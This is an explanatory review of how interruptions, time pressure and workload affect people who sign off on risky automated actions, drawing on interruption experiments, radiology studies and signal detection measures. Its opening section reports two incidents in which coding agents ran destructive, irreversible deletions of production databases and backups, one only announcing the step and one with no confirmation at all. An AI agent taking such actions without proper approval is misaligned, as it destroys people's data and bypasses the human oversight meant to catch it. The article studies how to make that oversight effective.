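# Protected review time and the effect of interruptions on human sign-off of high-stakes automated decisions

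## What a sign-off requires and how its quality is measured

Many automated systems can propose a risky action but may not carry it out until a person approves it. That person is the reviewer, and their decision to approve or refuse the action is the sign-off. Insurance doctors sign off on claim denials prepared by software, air defence crews on missile launches, and programmers on commands from coding agents, which are programs built on a language model that write code and run it on live systems. The safeguard works only if the reviewer catches the occasional bad proposal among many good ones, and interruptions, short deadlines and other work can make that harder.

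Suppose a coding agent asks to delete a database, giving the command and explaining that it will tidy up the account by removing leftover copies. Approval saves an hour's work if the explanation is right, but destroys the company's records if the command targets the production database, the live one that customers depend on. The reviewer therefore has to find out which database the command would delete.

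Something close to this happened on 26 February 2026 to the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who described it under the name alexeyondata in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. He was using the agent Claude Code with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure according to a "state file" listing what already exists. Grigorev had moved to a new computer without that file, so Terraform treated the account as empty and the agent began to build a second copy of everything. He noticed, stopped it and told it to delete the duplicates. While it worked, he transferred an archive containing the missing file from his old computer. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. It then announced that it would run "terraform destroy", since Terraform should remove what Terraform had made. That seemed logical to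 Grigorev, and he let it run. The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of course submissions, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a hidden copy and restored it a day later. The agent had announced the step without formally asking for approval, so Grigorev had only a chance to object, which is weaker than a sign-off, but he needed the same things to use it well.

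### Evidence, time, competence and authority

Grigorev needed evidence beyond the agent's message, which gave a plausible reason but did not mention the file where the danger lay. He could have studied the message for ten minutes without discovering the danger. He needed time to open and read the file, and enough competence to know what a state file does. He also needed the authority to refuse, which he had because the system was his own.

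Many reviewers have that authority formally but not in practice. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in EU institutions, gives an example in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Between 2014 and 2019, an algorithm in Polish employment offices sorted job seekers into three categories of support. Client advisers could formally override it, but they had excessive workloads and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. More time per case would not have helped advisers whose managers prohibited overrides.

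*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz and colleagues, 2024) gives a more abstract list of requirements: causal power (the means to intervene), epistemic access (enough knowledge to recognise the risk), self-control (which a tired or drunk reviewer lacks) and fitting intentions (the will to do the job properly). The list does not include time, though a reviewer without it has little chance of epistemic access. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) splits the knowledge requirement into three steps. The relevant cue must be available, and the reviewer must detect it and interpret it correctly. Grigorev's state file was available, but he did not detect the swap. The paper lists showing a cue too briefly as one obstacle to detection.

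All of this assumes that the action waits for someone. In April 2026, an agent at PocketOS, a small maker of software for car rental firms, deleted the production database and its backups in nine seconds, as Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, there was no confirmation step. The case is not evidence about human attention, because nobody had a decision to make.

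### Four pressures

People who say reviewers are "too busy" may mean any of four conditions, including interruption and time pressure. An interruption makes the reviewer leave a check for another task before finishing it, such as when a colleague phones while she is halfway through the state file. Time pressure means having less time for a check than she would choose to take, whether because of a deadline, a quota or a queue. She can be under severe time pressure even if nothing interrupts her. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave people with experience in the subject 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or under 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this approach ineffective and frustrating.

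Competing demands are other work the reviewer must do in the same period as the check, such as writing her own code. They can make a check worse even if nothing interrupts it, because she starts late or hurries to get back to her other work. Time on task is how long she has been checking without a break. People are poorly suited to watching for rare errors for long stretches, and the EDPS notes that vigilance declines when a system seldom fails visibly. Approval fatigue is a related decline in attention to approval requests as they repeat, but it can also build up over weeks of scattered prompts with plenty of rest between them.

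These conditions worsen one another. Competing work causes interruptions, and each interruption reduces the time left before a deadline. They still need different remedies. Protected review time is a period in which a reviewer is free of interruptions and other duties and has enough time for each check. It does not reduce time on task, and could make the problem worse, because an interruption such as a phone call also gives the reviewer a break from checking.

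### Speed against accuracy

Much of the harm from time pressure comes from the speed-accuracy trade-off. On the same task, a person who decides faster tends to make more mistakes. The usual explanation is that people gather evidence gradually before they decide. A reviewer looks at one cue after another, each favoring approval or refusal, until she has enough evidence to choose. If she settles for less evidence, she finishes sooner and makes more mistakes. A deadline has the same effect because it cuts this process short.

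Extra time helps less as the check goes on. In ten seconds the reviewer of the deletion request may see which account the command addresses. In another two minutes she can open the state file and compare it with the list of live resources. After that she has probably seen everything that matters. How soon extra time stops helping depends on the decision. The EDPS contrasts confirming that a picture shows a person driving with judging whether it shows an offence, which takes longer. A fixed time per item will be too long for some checks and too short for others.

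The trade-off between speed and accuracy also makes comparisons unreliable. Two equally able reviewers can differ in both speed and errors just because one chose to be more careful. If a study reports only people's speed under pressure, or only their errors, readers can't tell whether those people changed strategy or lost ability.

### The measures and what they miss

The simplest measure of sign-off quality is the error rate against known correct answers. In live work, those answers are rarely available for every decision. A wrongly approved deletion is soon discovered, but a wrongly refused one rarely is, because nobody runs the command. Some decisions have no objective answer. Errors also need to be sorted by type, because an overall error rate can hide overreliance, which means accepting an automated recommendation that is wrong. If one action in a hundred is harmful, a reviewer who approves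 everything without looking is right 99% of the time.

When the correct decision for real cases is unknown, an organisation can still measure how often reviewers catch bad ones by mixing in seeded test items, which are cases known to be bad. Airports do this with fictional weapons in X-ray images. For a coding agent, the item might be a destructive command that the system quietly blocks if the reviewer approves it. Seeded items test only for errors that somebody thought of in advance, and they make bad cases more common. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) reviews several experiments in which people flagged fewer bags, both dangerous and harmless, when dangerous ones were rare. So if one real action in a thousand is harmful and the tests raise the share to one in fifty, reviewers will probably catch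 a larger share of the test items than they would of harmful actions without the tests.

Resumption lag is the time between the end of an interruption and the first action on the original task. It reflects the effort of finding one's place again, and a computer can log it, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer found the right place. A reviewer who resumes within a second but skips an unread line scores better than one who takes ten seconds and restarts the list.

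Review duration is just as easy to log and easier to misread. A one-second review of a forty-line plan shows that the reviewer didn't read it, but a less extreme short review may mean that the reviewer is an expert who knows where to look, or that the case is obvious. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of sixteen words contained a given theme. Some had help from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. Those who received only a recommendation took 28.9 seconds per decision on average, and those who received tools for exploring the evidence, with no recommendation, took 48.5. Accuracy did not differ significantly, though this doesn't prove it was equal, and word puzzles are very different from production databases.

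A longer review can also change the kind of error a reviewer makes. Sterchi and colleagues told professional airport screeners to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Among the 21 of 31 screeners who flagged more bags as a result, the average time for a correctly cleared bag rose from 6.8 to 11.2 seconds. These screeners caught 90% of familiar prohibited items, up from 79%, but also flagged 25% of harmless bags, up from 9%.

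Interpreting a refusal rate requires knowing how often the system is wrong, and a low rate is often not a sign of poor review. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool and also calls the officers' independent judgment into question. Perfect reviewers would agree with the system 95% of the time if it were right that often. But if it is right only 80% of the time, the officers accepted at least three quarters of its errors.

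Eye tracking records where a reviewer looked, which does not reliably show what the reviewer noticed. In the airport experiment, under normal instructions, screeners looked at unfamiliar prohibited items in 74% of the images that contained them but flagged only 58%. With familiar items and the stricter instruction, they flagged 90%, although the tracker recorded a look at only 74%. They presumably saw some of those items in their peripheral vision, and the tracker may have missed other glances.

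Workload questionnaires rely on the reviewer's own report. The best known, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), has people rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. High scores can show that a reviewer is near her limit before errors appear. Low scores are harder to interpret, because a reviewer who has stopped reading the requests will also truthfully report a light workload.

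In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe the difficulty of testing human oversight as balancing simple but possibly ineffective checklists against empirical tests that take a lot of resources in every new setting. Whether a review also counts as meaningful under European law is a further question.

### Telling poor discrimination from readiness to approve

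Even a reliable catch rate is an incomplete measure, because a reviewer can catch every harmful action by refusing everything. Signal detection theory, a statistical model of decisions on uncertain evidence, measures the ability to distinguish cases separately from the general tendency to say yes or no. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who oversee AI. The calculation uses H, the share of harmful actions that the reviewer refuses, and F, the share of harmless ones that she refuses.

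d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a distance along the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.02) is about −2.05. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the reviewer tells harmful proposals from harmless ones; a value of zero means she can't tell them apart. Decision bias, c, measures her general tendency to approve or refuse. With this formula, a positive c means she leans towards approval.

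Each proposal can be modeled as arousing some amount of suspicion in the reviewer. Suspicion varies around an average of zero for harmless proposals and around a higher average for harmful ones, and d′ is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations. The reviewer refuses any proposal that arouses more suspicion than her threshold.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 proposed actions, 10 are harmful. A careful reviewer has H = 0.80 and F = 0.02, but under pressure her H falls to 0.50. How to interpret that drop depends on F.

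| Reviewer | Harmful actions refused (of 10) | Harmless actions refused (of 990) | Correct decisions (of 1,000) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 | about 20 | 978 | 2.90 | 0.61 |
| Under pressure, F still 0.02 | 5 | about 20 | 975 | 2.05 | 1.03 |
| Under pressure, F about 0.002 | 5 | about 2 | 993 | 2.90 | 1.45 |

If F stays at 0.02, her threshold hasn't moved, but harmful actions stand out less than they did, so she discriminates less well. (c rises here too, because the formula measures the threshold from the midpoint between the two averages, and that midpoint has moved. An auditor who looked only at c would wrongly conclude that she had raised her threshold.) If F falls to about 0.002, harmful actions stand out as clearly as before, but she has raised her threshold and approves more readily. Five harmful actions get through in both cases, up from two. In the second case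 her overall accuracy rises from 97.8% to 99.3%, so a manager who tracks accuracy would think she had improved.

The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer whose d′ has fallen needs help telling harmful actions from harmless ones, such as more time, fewer interruptions, or the state file displayed next to the command. Telling her to be stricter would be a poor substitute. At a d′ of 2.05, getting back to eight catches out of ten means refusing about 11% of harmless actions, some 112 of them where she used to refuse 20. A reviewer whose threshold has moved can get back to eight catches with the same 20 needless refusals as before, but extra time may do nothing for her if a target or an annoyed boss moved the threshold. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI outputs, and in that case the target should change. In practice the two problems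 overlap, since a reviewer who approves so readily that she stops looking will soon lose her sensitivity as well.

The threshold does seem to shift sometimes without a change in discrimination. In the word-puzzle experiment, all three designs with an AI recommendation changed c by 0.19 to 0.34 relative to working without AI, while d′ did not differ significantly between conditions. Benk and Miller count "yes, the theme is there" as the hit, so their c fell as people became readier to say yes. Participants who knew more about the task discriminated better, but knowledge had no effect on c. Subject-matter training may therefore do little for a reviewer who approves too readily.

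Finding out which problem an organisation has is harder than the table suggests. Ten harmful actions are far too few to measure a reviewer's catch rate. If she refuses five of them, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate runs from about 19% to 81%. d′ is also infinite or undefined whenever H or F equals 0 or 1, so analysts usually add a small constant to the counts. With 10 harmful actions and 990 harmless ones, the common version of this correction gives a d′ of about 1.6 for a reviewer who approved all 1,000 without looking.

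The formula for d′ also assumes that suspicion varies as much among harmful actions as among harmless ones. For baggage Sterchi and colleagues found that it doesn't, perhaps because some prohibited items are much easier to recognise than others. When their screeners flagged more bags, d′ for familiar items fell from 2.25 to 2.01, while a measure that allows for the unequal spread hardly moved. That measure is

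d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s·z(F)]

where s is the spread among harmless cases divided by the spread among harmful ones. Their estimates of s were around 0.5 to 0.6. If harmful agent commands vary in the same way, the reviewer in the bottom row of the table has lost sensitivity after all: at s = 0.5 her d_a drops from 2.36 to 1.83. Nobody should carry the baggage value over to software on trust, and Sterchi and colleagues themselves warn that it may not hold in related fields. They advise analysts to start with the plain values of H and F, and to work out sensitivity only if both have moved in the same direction, once with s = 1 and once with s = 0.5.

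## Laboratory experiments on interrupted tasks

Most laboratory research on interruptions uses tasks with several steps in a fixed order, because a computer can then record exactly where a person resumes. These experiments are good evidence of how a reviewer loses her place in a long check, but weaker evidence of whether she can still judge a single proposal correctly after an interruption.

### How a suspended goal fades

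The standard explanation comes from Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*. They define a goal as a mental representation of an intention to do something, such as "compare line 12 of this plan with the list of live databases". They argue that people store goals like any other memory, with no special protection against forgetting. Each goal has a level of activation, roughly how readily it comes to mind, and the most active goal directs what the person does next. Without outside help, activation follows

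m = ln(n / √T)

where m is the activation, n is how many times the person has brought the goal to mind, and T is the number of seconds since she formed it. Concentrating on a goal raises n quickly, at up to about ten retrievals a second in the model. When she turns to something else, n stops growing while T continues, so activation falls.

Suppose a reviewer concentrates on line 12 for two seconds and then answers the phone. She did the same for line 11 ten seconds earlier. If she thinks of neither during the call, the formula gives these values:

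| Seconds into the call | Activation of line 12 | Activation of line 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.75 | 1.45 |
| 30 | 1.26 | 1.13 |
| 60 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

The call brings new goals, and one that gets two seconds of concentration starts with an activation of 2.65, well above that of line 12. The gap in activation between lines 12 and 11 also shrinks, from 0.90 to less than 0.1 after a minute. Because activation fluctuates randomly from moment to moment, such a small gap makes it easy to return to the wrong line.

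The line 12 goal can't recover by itself, because newer goals remain more active. A cue has to raise its activation, which Altmann and Trafton call priming. The cue can be anything the reviewer sees or thinks of that she already associates with the goal. She forms that association only if she attends to the cue and the goal at about the same time, before she leaves the task.

The model conflicts with the popular belief, dating to the psychologist Bluma Zeigarnik's 1927 work, that unfinished tasks stay on people's minds. *Interruption, recall and resumption*, a meta-analysis by Ghibellini and Meier (2025), begins by noting that the memory advantage for unfinished tasks has proven very hard to replicate. Altmann and Trafton themselves tested the model by simulating people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that requires them to set goals aside while they move smaller discs out of the way.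 Their claims about phone calls and alarms were predictions that later experiments had to test.

### What the model predicts

A longer interruption should do more damage, but each extra second should matter less than the one before. In the table, line 12 loses 0.90 in the first ten seconds but only 0.33 between 30 and 60 seconds. What the person does during the interruption should matter too, because it determines how many new goals compete with the old one. Using a similar puzzle, the Tower of London, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to retrieve an interrupted goal when the interruption was longer and when the interrupting task was more complex.

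A warning before an interruption should help if it gives the person time to connect her goal with a cue before she leaves the task. A ringing phone does this because she can look at line 12 once more before picking up, but a window that immediately covers the screen leaves her no time to do so.

A cue left on the screen should help a reviewer resume her task only if she noticed it before the interruption, sees it again afterwards, and associates it with few other goals. A bookmark beside the line where she stopped would work, but a heading that appears above every line would remind her of all the lines equally.

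### Interruptions of three to four seconds

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) examined how short an interruption can be and still cause errors. It tested 300 students on a task with seven steps, ordered by the letters of the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a choice between two answers about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, for instance, the student reported whether one character was underlined or in italics, and at R whether one was red or yellow. After L the sequence began again at U. Every display contained the material for all seven steps, so the students had to remember which step came next.

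About every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters into it. In the first experiment, 200 students typed four characters per interruption, which took 4.4 seconds on average. In the second, 100 students typed two characters, which took 2.8 seconds, about as long as one ordinary step.

| | 4.4-second interruptions | 2.8-second interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong step chosen right after an interruption | 5.8% | 4.3% |
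| Wrong step chosen later on | 1.8% | 2.0% |

The longer interruptions tripled the rate of sequence errors, which are steps done out of order, and the shorter ones doubled it. That is about four extra errors per hundred interruptions in the first experiment and two in the second. The effect lasted only one step. Students who chose the right step were no more likely than usual to answer it wrongly, so the interruption seems to have affected their memory of their place in the sequence, not their attention in general.

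Participants also hardly slowed down. They took 3.04 seconds over the next step after the longer interruptions, instead of 2.73, and had no significant delay after the shorter ones. A manager who logged only resumption lag would have seen almost no sign of a problem.

Fading over time can't be the whole explanation, because the shorter interruption took no longer than a normal step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that each step normally primes the next one for as long as the person is attending to it. Typing two letters moves the person's attention elsewhere and stops the priming.

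The most common error after the 4.4-second interruptions was repeating the step just finished. A reviewer checking line by line who repeats a line loses a few seconds but lets nothing through, whereas one who skips a line can miss the one dangerous command. The total error rate therefore overstates the danger to this kind of check. Keeping one's place was also harder in the experiment than in many real checks, because the students saw a new display at every step, while a plan on a screen keeps its line numbers. In addition, the experimenters told anyone who scored above 90% in a block to go faster.

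Shorter sequences seem less prone to errors after interruptions. *Examining the cognitive processes underlying resumption costs in task-interruption contexts* used a task with only three or four steps. Interruptions slowed the next step but did not increase sequence errors or wrong answers, possibly because people can easily keep their place in such a short list.

### Interruptions at better and worse moments

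A person who has just finished one part of a task has less to remember, so an interruption at that moment should disrupt her less. *If Not Now, When?* (Adamczyk and Bailey, 2004) tested this with everyday computer work. First, 25 people watched recordings of three tasks and marked where one part ended and another began. Then 16 other people performed the tasks, which were correcting a document, summarising a short video and finding a publication on the web. A news story filled the screen at a supposedly good moment, a bad one or a random one, and the participant had to pick a headline for it. Some trials had no interruption.

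People reported less annoyance, frustration and time pressure when the story came at a good moment than at a bad one. (The paper reports annoyance as 56% lower at the best moment than at the worst in one place, and as 56% higher at the worst than at the best in another. These can't both be right, because a 56% rise corresponds to a 36% reduction.) But timing had no significant effect on resumption lag or on the time people spent on the task. The software recorded events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small differences. The researchers did not report whether people made more mistakes.

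The choice of moments also made the predicted result more likely. In the video task, the bad moment came during the clip, when the pop-up covered the picture while the narration continued. The good moment came after the participant had written the summary but before saving it, when there was little left to forget. A designer can cite this study as evidence that holding approval requests until a natural break makes them less annoying, but not as evidence that it improves decisions.

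Hirsch, Moretti and colleagues (2025), in *Opportune moments for task interruptions*, tested timing with a more tightly controlled task. Forty-eight students classified digits in a sequence of six steps, which the researchers expected them to remember as two groups of three. The researchers measured disruption as how much worse students did on the step after an interruption than on the same step in an uninterrupted sequence. Interruptions before the third step, inside the first group, were more disruptive than those before the fourth, at the boundary between the groups, which fits the idea that natural breaks are better moments to interrupt. However, interruptions before the second step, also inside the first group, were less disruptive than those before the third too, so the boundary can't be the whole explanation.

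The researchers expected the third step to be especially vulnerable when it repeated the kind of classification used in the first. Their theory was that people suppress a task when they leave it and must overcome that suppression to return. They found no such difference. Each step was a single quick choice about a digit, so the results are of little use for deciding when to interrupt a two-minute review of a deletion request.

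### Warnings and cues

In *Preparing to resume an interrupted task*, Trafton, Altmann and colleagues (2003) studied 17 employees of the US Naval Research Laboratory to test the value of a warning before an interruption. The participants planned tank missions on a computer, deciding how much fuel and ammunition each tank should carry. Ten times in each 20-minute session, the program interrupted them for about 30 seconds with a second task, classifying aircraft and missile sites as hostile or neutral. Eight participants got an eight-second warning, with the keyboard and mouse frozen, and the other nine got none. When participants returned to planning, the software moved the cursor to a corner and deactivated every window so that neither could mark their place.

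Participants thought aloud throughout. Without being told to, those who received a warning prepared to resume the task in an average of 13.5 of 30 interruptions, compared with 3.1 for those who did not. One reminded himself to reduce a tank's ammunition. Most of these reminders were about what to do next, and 79% referred to something visible on the screen, which fits the model's emphasis on cues.

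In the first session, the warning saved about four seconds at resumption. From the second session onwards, the advantage was no longer significant because the people without a warning had learned to resume faster. Even in the first session, the eight-second pause took longer than the time it saved, though Trafton and colleagues expect from the model that one or two seconds would work as well. The study measured how quickly people resumed the mission, which does not show whether their plans were better.

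Some evidence suggests that cues reduce errors as well as delay. In *The influence of interface attributes and interaction elements* (2025), clear guidance about the context when people returned to a task shortened resumption lag and reduced wrong selections. Such guidance may work differently from the cues in the model. A message that reads "you had checked lines 1 to 11" shows the reviewer where she stopped, so she needs no earlier association to use it. But the message has to be right. If the software counts a line as checked because it appeared on the screen, the reviewer may skip a line she never read.

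Altmann and colleagues note that most earlier studies found the opposite of their result, with long delays after an interruption but no increase in errors. They suggest that the richer displays in many of those studies let people take time to work out where they had been. If so, a deadline could cause errors by taking that time away. A reviewer who faces both interruptions and time pressure would then do worse than we would expect from experiments that tested each separately.

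### When interruptions do no harm

People can adapt to interruptions, as the tank planners did, but adapting may slow their uninterrupted work. In *Opposite effects of interruption frequency on performance*, Radović, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) gave four groups a five-step task. They interrupted either 25% or 75% of a group's task runs, with either one or three interruptions in each interrupted run. Both groups with interruptions in 75% of runs resumed the task faster and more accurately than the group with the fewest interruptions. But the group with the most interruptions was slower than all the others in uninterrupted runs.

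This finding is hard to explain with the memory-for-goals model. Under that model, frequent interruptions make people retrieve their goals more often, which should strengthen those goals and improve performance in every run. Radović and colleagues argue that people instead change strategy and stay ready for the next interruption, which slows them when none comes. If reviewers do the same, a log of their resumption lags would not include the slowdown on checks that were not interrupted.

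Earlier results on the effect of interruption frequency conflict. Radović and colleagues describe an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which people solved business problems, such as ranking warehouses by estimated cost, and were slower and made more errors when interrupted more often. They also describe an experiment by Monk in which people resumed their task faster and more accurately when interrupted every 10 seconds than every 30. The results may differ partly because Speier's team measured performance on the whole problem, while Monk measured it right after each interruption.

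An interruption can improve performance on the main task. Trafton and colleagues mention that it can relieve boredom or make a person more alert. Altmann and colleagues cite Ariga and Lleras (2011), who argued that attention fades during long monitoring because people get used to the task, and that a brief break renews their focus on the goal. A reviewer two hours into a queue of nearly identical requests might therefore benefit from a phone call, especially if it comes between requests.

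### From ordered steps to judging a proposal

The UNRAVEL results apply best to checks with many parts. Someone verifying forty lines of an infrastructure plan has to know which lines she has covered, and an interruption of a few seconds can make her lose her place. A visible record of her progress should mostly solve this problem.

These results apply much less well to deciding whether a single command is safe. Interruptions did not increase wrong answers within a step, but they always came between steps, so no student had to stop halfway through a judgement. Each answer also depended only on what was on the screen. The reviewer of the deletion request has to combine the account name from one window with the list of resources in another, and may have to remember a warning she read before the phone rang. Finally, harmful requests are rare, which gives a reviewer a reason to expect that the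 next one is fine, whereas the UNRAVEL students had no such reason to favour one answer.

*The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* comes closer to sign-off because it concerns people who are partway through a decision. Its results fit the idea that people remember only some of what they saw before an interruption and combine it with what they look at afterwards. If so, a reviewer might approve a deletion without recalling the one detail that counted against it, even though she had read every line and a record of her progress showed a complete check.

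An approval request can also interrupt other work, such as a programmer's own coding. The sign-off is then the interrupting task, like the news story in Adamczyk and Bailey's experiment, and what matters is how well people perform it, which most of these experiments barely examined. Adamczyk and Bailey found no effect of timing on how long people spent on the story, and Trafton and colleagues found no effect of a warning on how quickly or accurately people classified aircraft. The two studies had 16 and 17 participants, too few to rule out a modest effect.

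## Radiologists interrupted while reading scans

A computed tomography (CT) scan consists of hundreds of images, each a slice through the body. A radiologist scrolls through these mostly normal images, looks for signs of disease, decides what any abnormality is and dictates a report that other doctors will act on. A reviewer who searches a long infrastructure plan for one destructive line has a similar job. Neither has a fixed order of steps to follow, so both have to remember which places they have checked. The radiologists in the following studies had no machine recommendation in front of them, so the results concern how well people search and judge and provide little evidence about how readily they accept a proposal.

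Radiologists often can't read a long scan without being interrupted. Patient Safety Solutions cites a count of 72 phone calls in an average 12-hour night shift, and Health Imaging's *On-call and in-demand* gives a 59% chance of interruption for a scan that takes ten minutes to read.

### Losing one's place in a lung scan

In *Distraction in diagnostic radiology*, Williams and Drew (2017) tested how interruptions affect this kind of search, though not with radiologists. The 26 people in their first experiment were mostly young students without medical training, who learned to look for lung nodules, small growths that can indicate cancer. Each person searched 20 chest scans, each containing 2 to 11 artificial nodules. In half of the scans, ten arithmetic problems interrupted the search after 30 to 60 seconds and took about 38 seconds to solve. Participants were told to be accurate and had no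 time limit.

Excluding time spent on the arithmetic, the students took 8% longer on interrupted scans than on uninterrupted ones (197 seconds and 183 seconds). They missed 1.82 nodules per interrupted scan and 1.89 per uninterrupted scan, and looked at about the same share of the lung (42% and 40%). The reported test implies a 95% confidence interval for the difference in missed nodules from about 0.26 fewer per interrupted scan to 0.12 more, which is fairly good evidence that the interruptions did little harm to accuracy.

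Eye tracking suggested that students spent the extra time searching some areas again. After the arithmetic, they returned to the quarter of the lung they had just left only 23% of the time, no better than chance. Over the next 30 seconds, 45% of their fixations were on places they had already seen, compared with 41% without an interruption, and the students who did this most also tended to lose the most time. They seem to have searched again because they had forgotten where they had looked, as the memory-for-goals model would predict.

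A second experiment, with 27 students, found a 13% increase in search time. One student accounted for much of the increase, and without that person it fell just short of statistical significance. Harder arithmetic problems lengthened the interruption from 41 to 66 seconds but did not add to search time. This result fits poorly with the model, which predicts more damage from longer interruptions. Williams and Drew suggest that even the easy problems stopped students from mentally rehearsing their place, so the harder ones caused no further disruption.

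### Phone calls to practising radiologists

In *Quantifying the costs of interruption during diagnostic radiology interpretation*, Drew, Williams and colleagues (2018) studied 34 radiologists, many still in training, who wore eye-tracking glasses. Eighteen worked through a list of 11 cases at the University of Utah. Four cases contained an abnormality that doctors had missed in practice. About three minutes into two of these four, the phone rang and a recorded voice posing as a clinician asked for a quick diagnosis of another patient, which took 2.2 minutes on average. The researchers varied which cases they interrupted so they could compare the same case with and without a call. The reading times given here exclude time spent on the other patient.

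| | Minutes on interrupted case | Minutes on uninterrupted case | Correct, interrupted | Correct, uninterrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First call | 11.1 | 8.8 | 44% | 61% |
| Second call | 7.0 | 7.1 | 47% | 41% |

Only the extra time after the first call was statistically significant. Drew and colleagues report no effect on accuracy, but the difference after the first call amounts to 8 of 18 radiologists being correct instead of 11, and a sample this small could easily miss a serious effect.

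The results did look different in one case, a broken breastbone, which six of ten uninterrupted radiologists found but only one of eight interrupted radiologists did. Five of those eight never looked near the bone. Skipping a region of a scan because of an interruption would be like skipping a line in a plan. However, the researchers singled out this case after seeing the results. Their t-test gave a p-value of 0.042, but an exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives about 0.07.

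After a call, the radiologists spent more of the next 30 seconds looking at the dictation screen and less looking at the scan. They probably used the half-finished report to remind themselves what they had covered. Drew and colleagues worry about the cases where total time did not rise, because time spent on the report then left less time for the images.

The other 16 radiologists, tested at a conference, had to stop and fill in a paper questionnaire. This caused no significant delay, and the interrupted scans contained no critical abnormality to miss. Several participants said that real interruptions are worse, especially repeated ones and those that take them out of the room. They said they often start a case again after such interruptions, though nobody did so in either experiment.

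### Experiments in which accuracy fell

Wynn and colleagues, whose results Health Imaging reported, showed 23 radiologists 30 chest X-rays, of which ten were normal, ten had an obvious pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall) and ten had a subtle one. A 30-second task interrupted three readings of each kind. Interrupted readings took only about two seconds longer, but accuracy fell by 17% on the subtle cases and rose by 6% on the normal ones. The radiologists had become more willing to call an image normal, which for a reviewer would be a shift towards approval.

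Interruptions had a different effect in mammography. In *Impact of Interruptions During Screening Mammography on Physician Well-Being and Patient Care* (Yoon, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024), nine breast radiologists read 150 mammograms, 25 of them with subtle cancers, both in uninterrupted batches and with interruptions. Interruptions lowered accuracy from 73.6% to 69.5% and raised the recall rate, the share of patients called back for more tests, from 31.4% to 35.4%, but did not significantly change reading time.

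If accuracy here means the share of all cases judged correctly, the two averages imply that the radiologists recalled about 16 of the 25 patients with cancer in both conditions, but that interruptions raised the number recalled among the 125 patients without cancer from about 31 to 37. Sensitivity (d′) fell from about 1.07 to 0.92, so the radiologists were slightly worse at telling the cases apart when interrupted. Perhaps radiologists who are unsure after an interruption choose the cautious option, which in screening is another test. That is a guess, and it doesn't explain why Wynn's radiologists showed the opposite tendency.

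Of the radiology experiments, this one comes closest to testing protected review time. Its result favours protection, but it had nine participants from one institution and a p-value of 0.049. Hospitals can at least reduce the number of interruptions. Banziger, McNeil and colleagues (2022), in *Simple changes to the reporting environment produce a large reduction*, observed a Scottish reporting room for 20 hours before and 20 hours after changes of this kind. They counted disruptive events but did not measure how many errors the changes prevented.

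### Telephone calls and busy shifts

*Do telephone call interruptions have an impact on radiology resident diagnostic accuracy?* (Balint, Steenburg and Lin, 2014) examined real shifts at a children's hospital. One resident, a doctor in training, covered each 14-hour shift and wrote preliminary reports, which a senior radiologist checked the next morning. Over 13 months, the senior radiologists found 51 major discrepancies. Phone calls averaged 4.23 in the hour before a discrepant report, compared with 3.24 for shifts without a major discrepancy. Each additional call in that hour was associated with a 12% higher likelihood of an error. The number of calls over the whole shift did not differ significantly between shifts with and without a major discrepancy.

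Calls could be related to errors without causing them. Kansagra, who helped produce the count of 72 calls a night, told Health Imaging that a busy hospital has busy scanners and busy phones. His team found that calls rose with the number of CT scans. A resident with more scans to read has less time for each and more chances to make a mistake, so errors would be more common in hours with many calls even if the calls did no harm. Workload does seem to matter by itself. AuntMinnie's *Higher neuro reading volume leads to more diagnostic errors* reports a study in which radiologists read an average of 46.6 exams in shifts with an error and 34.1 in shifts without one.

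Balint and colleagues seem to have compared the hour before an error with an ordinary hour, since their comparison figure of 3.24 calls an hour is close to the 3.14 for shifts without a discrepancy (44.02 calls over 14 hours). The hour before a correct report would have been a fairer comparison, because residents write more reports in busy hours and that hour may also contain more calls than usual. The phone log also included outgoing calls, according to AuntMinnie's *Hold the phone*. A difficult scan may therefore have caused both a call and an error, if a resident phoned a colleague about it and then misread it.

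### Reading at twice the usual speed

An experiment with five senior radiologists tested the effect of speed alone. The researchers first measured how long each normally took to report a scan of the abdomen and pelvis. Each then read 12 scans at that pace and 12 others of similar difficulty at twice the speed. Major misses rose from 6 in 60 cases (10%) to 16 in 60 (27%), and four of the five did worse.

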